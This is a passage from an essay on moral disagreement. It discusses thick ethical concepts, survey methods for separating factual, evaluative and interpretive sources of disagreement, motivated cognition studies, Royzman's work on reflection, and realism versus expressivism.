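A mother who says that the teacher was cruel both describes what he did and condemns him for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* calls words like "cruel", "generous" and "selfish" *thick*, and words like "wrong" and "good", which contain very little description of the act, *thin*. If people think about caning mainly in thick words, researchers may be unable to measure their beliefs and their values separately.

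Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that nobody can divide "cruel" into a factual part and an evaluative part. A parent who describes a child's teacher as "very cruel" has criticized him both as a teacher and as a person, and doesn't need to add that he is not a good teacher. Yet a historian can use the same word just to report that a regime's cruelties provoked rebellions.

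As Putnam reads him, R. M. Hare split the meaning of "cruel" into a factual part, roughly "causing deep suffering", and a judgment that the act was wrong. Putnam replies that "causing deep suffering" doesn't pick out the same acts as "cruel". Before anesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally being cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to stop him from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Putnam concludes that to use the word well, people must be able to imagine the point of view of someone who objects to cruelty. John McDowell had argued similarly that an outsider who didn't try to understand why a community admires certain acts couldn't predict which new acts its members would praise.

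Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, accept that people need to know a community's values to predict how it will use a thick word, but deny that this makes the word impossible to analyze. The factual part of its meaning could limit which acts the word covers without fully determining them. On their analysis, calling a distribution of goods "just" means that it is good because of something about how it shares the goods out, without specifying what. Someone who wants equal shares and someone who wants to reward merit can mean the same thing by "just" and disagree about which distributions are good. Similarly, "cruel" might mean "wrong because of the way it harms someone", and parents in Groups A and B could share that meaning but disagree about whether six strokes of a cane are cruel.

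If this is right, it also eases Simon Blackburn's worry, discussed in Battaly's *Metaethics Meets Virtue Epistemology*, that people who rely on thick concepts are bound to talk past one another.

Survey researchers don't need to settle this debate, because they can describe the act without using the disputed word. They could tell both groups that a teacher hit a nine-year-old boy on the legs six times with a cane for talking, that the marks lasted three days, and that he cried for ten minutes. If both groups accept this description but only Group A calls the caning wrong, they aren't disagreeing about anything in the description.

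The description has to be one that neither group disputes, but it doesn't have to be free of values. Putnam thinks that even "suffering" has evaluative force. If some people in Group B objected to a question that said the boy "suffered", researchers could mention only the crying. The line between facts and values may therefore fall in different places in different surveys. Putnam accepts a modest distinction between ethical judgments and other judgments. He compares it to the distinction between chemical judgments and judgments outside chemistry, which is useful in some contexts but has no deep metaphysical significance.

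A plain description can still leave out what matters most. Perhaps the caning was cruel because the teacher felt contempt for the boy, which is hard to convey without a word like "contempt". If the researchers leave the contempt out of the question, some people will imagine it and others won't, and the researchers will have created a new difference in how people interpret the case.

Putnam also argues that values help people decide what the facts are. Scientists prefer theories that are simple and coherent, and they can't check whether these preferences lead to the truth without relying on them again. Suppose Group A trusts controlled studies of caning and Group B trusts the experience of elderly teachers. They may disagree about whether caning works because they disagree about what counts as good evidence. If their verdicts depend on whether caning works, their moral disagreement still has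 a factual source, but another controlled study probably won't resolve it.

Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, compares Putnam's position with Stevenson's, which keeps beliefs and attitudes apart. Faerna finds that both have much the same practical limit. Reasoning can settle many disputes within a community that shares standards, but it may fail between communities that don't. Putnam hopes that people can always discuss a dispute further, but Faerna asks how they would make progress if each side can justify its standards only by using those same standards.

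### Fetuses and ancestors

Some questions, such as whether a 12-week-old fetus is a person, are hard to classify as factual, evaluative or interpretive because people can disagree about them in several ways.

Maria believes God gives a fetus a soul at conception, and her brother believes there are no souls. If she came to think the soul arrives at birth, she would no longer call the fetus a person or object to abortion. They disagree about what exists, so their disagreement has a factual source, even though no experiment could settle it.

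Two doctors might agree that there are no souls and about everything a fetus can do at 12 weeks, but one thinks that every living human organism has a right to life, and the other thinks that only a being that has been conscious does. They would still disagree if they stopped using the word "person", so Chalmers's test suggests that the source is evaluative. Two lawyers might instead discover that one of them used "person" to mean a member of the human species and the other used it to mean anyone with legal rights. If they agreed about how the law should treat the fetus, their disagreement would have been interpretive.

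A man who says that a fetus is simply one of us is harder to classify. He doesn't mention a soul or anything the fetus can do, and when asked what he means, he repeats that it is a person. He may be using "person" to express what philosophers call a *dual character* concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an artist. A woman who makes sculptures for a living is an artist in one sense, but may not be in another if she falls short of what people think an artist should be. "Person" might likewise mean both a living human being and someone whom others must protect.

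A conditional question would not help much with this man. If he were asked to suppose that the fetus is not a person, he would have to set aside both his description of it and his claim that it should be protected. Researchers could instead ask him to suppose that the fetus will feel nothing, or that it has no soul, but he may reply that neither would change his view. That would rule out two factual explanations without showing whether his view rests on some other belief about what a fetus is or on a basic conviction about how to treat one. Recording his answer as unsorted would be more accurate than forcing it into a category.

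Beliefs about whether the dead can be harmed raise a similar problem. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly* (Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) discusses the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar, where people judge it wrong for a widow to eat fish. According to local beliefs, fish is a sexual stimulant, so a widow who eats it is more likely to have sex, and her husband's spirit might see her and be distressed. If this explains the rule, people there are trying to prevent harm, and they differ from Westerners mainly in what they believe about fish and the dead, even though the rule looks like a value that most Westerners lack.

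However, people who don't believe in spirits can still think it possible to harm the dead. A woman who promised her dying father that she would never sell the family house may feel that selling it would wrong him, although she is sure he will never know. Her husband may think that nothing can harm a dead man. They agree about what her father can see and feel, but disagree about whether a broken promise harms someone who never learns of it. Their disagreement is partly about what "harm" means and partly about what the living owe the dead.

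Researchers in Bhubaneswar could ask people to suppose that the dead see and feel nothing, and then ask whether a widow may eat fish. People who changed their answer to yes would have been relying on their belief about the husband's spirit. People who still said no might have another reason, such as loyalty to the husband, or might be unable to imagine that he isn't watching, or might have mentioned the spirit only to defend a rule they would keep anyway.

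### Beliefs that values have shaped

Values can influence what people believe, so a disagreement that looks factual may have begun as one about values. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues tested this in *They Saw a Protest* with a video of a political demonstration. They told half the participants that the demonstrators were outside an abortion clinic, protesting against abortion, and told the other half that they were outside a military recruitment center, protesting against the rule that then barred openly gay people from serving.

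The researchers had classified participants by two dimensions of their worldview. *Hierarchical* people prefer a society with clear differences of rank between groups, while *egalitarian* people want fewer such differences. *Individualists* think people should mostly look after themselves, and *communitarians* think society should look after its members. The table gives the percentage of each group who said that the protesters had blocked pedestrians:

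| Worldview | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment center |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56% | 35% |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76% | 45% |

Everyone watched the same video, but people were more likely to see blocking when they would probably have disliked the cause. Among hierarchical communitarians, the share who saw blocking differed by 35 percentage points depending on the cause.

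This is good evidence that what people thought the protest was about affected what they reported seeing, but weaker evidence that their values affected it directly. Someone who had read that protesters often obstruct abortion clinics might reasonably have interpreted unclear footage as showing obstruction, whatever she thought of abortion. People may also have used the word "blocking" more loosely for protesters they disliked, counting anyone who stood near the door. In that case their values would have changed how they understood the question, not what they believed had happened.

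Later replications have had mixed results in testing a related idea from Kahan's research, *motivated numeracy*, which is that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively to protect beliefs they value. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) studied the views of 746 Western Europeans on immigration instead of American views on gun control. They reproduced the effect but didn't find that highly numerate people were more polarized. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose researchers set their plan in advance, did not reproduce the original result. An earlier study by Ballarini and Sloman also reported a failure to replicate, although a guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether that study was a convincing replication.

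None of these studies repeated the protest experiment, so they don't show whether its result would hold up. But they do make it risky to assume that political loyalties generally distort factual beliefs. Tappin (2018) ran six studies of bias in Americans' political beliefs for *At the Intersection of Moral Psychology and Belief Formation*, and called the evidence for such an influence "relatively undiagnostic". One difficulty is that people with different loyalties usually also start with different beliefs. Someone who already has good reason to think that gun control works should be suspicious of a single study suggesting that it doesn't, even if they have no political loyalties.

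When values shape beliefs, researchers need to separate the immediate source of a verdict from its earlier causes. Suppose a father in Group B cares deeply about order, so he readily believes stories about boys who improved after a caning. He answers "not wrong" because he thinks caning works, and he would change his answer if he stopped thinking so. The immediate source of his verdict is a factual belief, which the value he places on order helped cause.

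The earlier example, in which 80% of Group B and 30% of Group A believed that caning works, shows how these two explanations fit together. For every ten extra believers, a group had eight extra "not wrong" answers, so the 50-point difference in belief produced the whole 40-point gap. Now suppose that the difference in belief would have been only 20 points if the two groups had always cared equally about order. The gap would then have been 0.8 × 20 = 16 points. The difference in belief is the immediate source of all 40 points, but the difference in values led to 24 of them by widening the difference in belief. Adding 40 and 24 would count those 24 points twice.

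Which figure matters depends on what someone wants to know. The immediate source shows what evidence could achieve, because the father would change his verdict if he came to accept that caning doesn't work. The earlier cause helps explain why he might refuse to accept that.

### Reasons people cannot report

When people explain a moral judgment, they may be guessing at their reasons. Haidt, who described moral dumbfounding, compares most moral reasoning to the work of a press secretary, who defends decisions without having made them. Royzman and colleagues point out that Haidt thinks people can change their own minds through private reflection but rarely do. He gives a larger role to arguments and pressure from other people.

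If Haidt is right, asking respondents why they object to caning will mostly reveal which justifications are popular in their group. People in Group A might mention lasting harm because they have often heard others mention it, even if they are really bothered by the thought of an angry adult hitting a child.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by changing a fact or the wording for a random half of the respondents and comparing the verdicts. Suppose 70% of Group A calls caning wrong when asked the original question, and most of them cite lasting harm while hardly any mention the teacher's anger. The share is 68% among people who read that the pupil came to no lasting harm, but 40% among people who instead read that the teacher was calm. If people accepted what they read, the teacher's anger affected their verdicts much more than the harm did. Respondents don't need to know what influenced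 them for this method to work, because each judges only the version she read.

Answers to conditional questions depend more on self-knowledge when the same person answers both versions, as in Wainryb's spanking study. Someone who sees only one version can't as easily make her answer match her own theory of why she judges as she does.

Even with random assignment, researchers still rely partly on self-report, because they have to ask people whether they believed the new information. But people can probably report whether they think a pupil was harmed more easily than why they condemned the caning. Researchers also can't tell from the comparison whether anger was the reason for any particular mother's verdict.

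### People who apply the same values differently

In 1906, the anthropologist and philosopher Edvard Westermarck suggested that people can disagree about an act because some examine it more carefully than others. He thought that most people judge an act by attaching a familiar label to its obvious features, while a careful judge examines the circumstances, motive and consequences. Two people could therefore reach different verdicts "even though the moral standard which they apply be exactly the same". This kind of disagreement doesn't fit easily into the factual, evaluative or interpretive category.

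Royzman and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 698 American adults recruited online, 572 of them in the main study. They measured reflection with three mathematical puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the main study, 36% of participants solved none of the puzzles and 25% solved all three.

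Participants also read short stories, and rated how wrong each act was. They then had to imagine a country where everyone had long ago decided that the act was OK, and say whether it would still be wrong for someone who grew up there. The percentages who said yes were:

| Act | Still wrong in the imagined country |
|---|---|
| Selling fake concert tickets | 84.4% |
| Keeping the cash from a rich man's lost wallet | 64.5% |
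| An adult brother and sister kissing passionately in secret | 64.3% |
| Wearing silk pajamas to the office | 19.6% |
| Switching from banana to blueberry muffins | 1.0% |

People who solved more puzzles were less likely to say that the kissing or the pajamas would still be wrong. Their scores were not significantly related to their answers about the tickets or the wallet. The odds of still condemning the siblings were about 26% lower for each extra puzzle solved, after adjusting for age, sex, politics and how much people notice their bodily feelings. If someone who solved none had a 70% chance of condemning them, a similar person who solved all three would have about a 49% chance.

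The result for the siblings also appeared among the other 126 participants, even after the researchers controlled for education and views on abortion and homosexuality. The result for the pajamas did not, perhaps because only 13.5% of these participants thought the pajamas would still be wrong.

In the main study, liberals showed a different pattern from reflective people. For all four main acts, including the fraud and the theft, liberals were less likely than conservatives to say that the act would still be wrong.

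These results count against the view that reflection only helps people defend what they already think, since reflection should then have little to do with which acts they condemn. They support Westermarck's conjecture less directly. The correlation between puzzle scores and answers about the siblings was only −0.17, and the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to reflect more. They also didn't establish that high and low scorers had the same ideals. Both groups condemned the fraud about equally often, but low scorers might have cared more about family roles or tradition in ways the study didn't measure.

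Royzman and colleagues nevertheless think that differences in reflection could explain some differences between cultures, even when their values and factual beliefs are the same. They suggest that people in Bhubaneswar might be unable or unwilling to imagine a society in which widows may properly eat fish. This is a guess, since all their participants were American. If it is right, it is another reason why some people keep their original verdicts when a conditional question changes the facts.

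It is debatable whether this makes reflection a fourth source. Someone who ignores the imagined country and judges the siblings by her own country's rules has answered a different question, so her answer could count as interpretive. That explanation doesn't work for every case. Two parents might both think that a punishment should fit the offense, and both read that a teacher caned a boy for shouting while he had a fever. One sees a disruptive pupil and approves without considering the fever. The other considers whether the boy could help shouting, and disapproves. They share the relevant value, have read the same facts and are judging the same caning, but only the second parent has used all the information.

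A model that predicts verdicts from readings, beliefs and weights alone would not capture differences in how carefully people apply their values. Researchers could look for such differences by asking a random half of each group to list the relevant circumstances before answering. If the gap between the groups were smaller among people who made the list, part of it may have come from how carefully people applied their values. This possibility also weakens the argument by elimination, because ruling out factual and interpretive sources no longer proves that the groups have different values.

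### Realists and expressivists

Calling a source of disagreement "evaluative" leaves open what kind of mental state a value is. Moral realists treat a disagreement about values as a conflict of beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think if one person says eating meat is wrong and another denies it, at least one must be mistaken, just as if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. Expressivists think moral judgments express attitudes such as disapproval or desire. On their view, the two people disagree because their attitudes clash, for example because they want things that can't both happen.

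For a moral realist, evaluative disagreements are also about facts, but moral ones. Realists and their opponents can both still distinguish factual from evaluative sources, provided the factual source is limited to beliefs about non-moral matters, such as whether caned pupils behave better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both sides can agree that moral disagreements often stem from conflicting non-moral beliefs and typically come with clashes of desire.

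Realists and expressivists can also keep most of the interpretive source, since both can accept that two people who picture different canings, or use an answer scale differently, may give different answers without disagreeing. The two schools are less likely to agree about cases where people define "wrong" differently. The realist Richard Boyd thinks that everyone who uses "good" in a moral context is talking about "a single objective property". If the same is true of "wrong", a father who thinks it means "against the rules" and a mother who thinks it means "cruel" may be talking about the same property, in which case at least one of them has a false belief about it. An expressivist could say that the parents disagree if the mother disapproves of the caning and the father doesn't, however each defines "wrong".

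Both theories can also explain priority weights. If Group A gives a child's pain twice the weight that Group B does, a realist can say that the groups have different beliefs about how much the pain matters, and an expressivist can say that Group A is more strongly opposed to it. Under either theory, researchers would estimate the same weights and expect the same response to new evidence about caning or a change in the wording. But they can't determine from those weights whether either group is mistaken about how much the pain matters.
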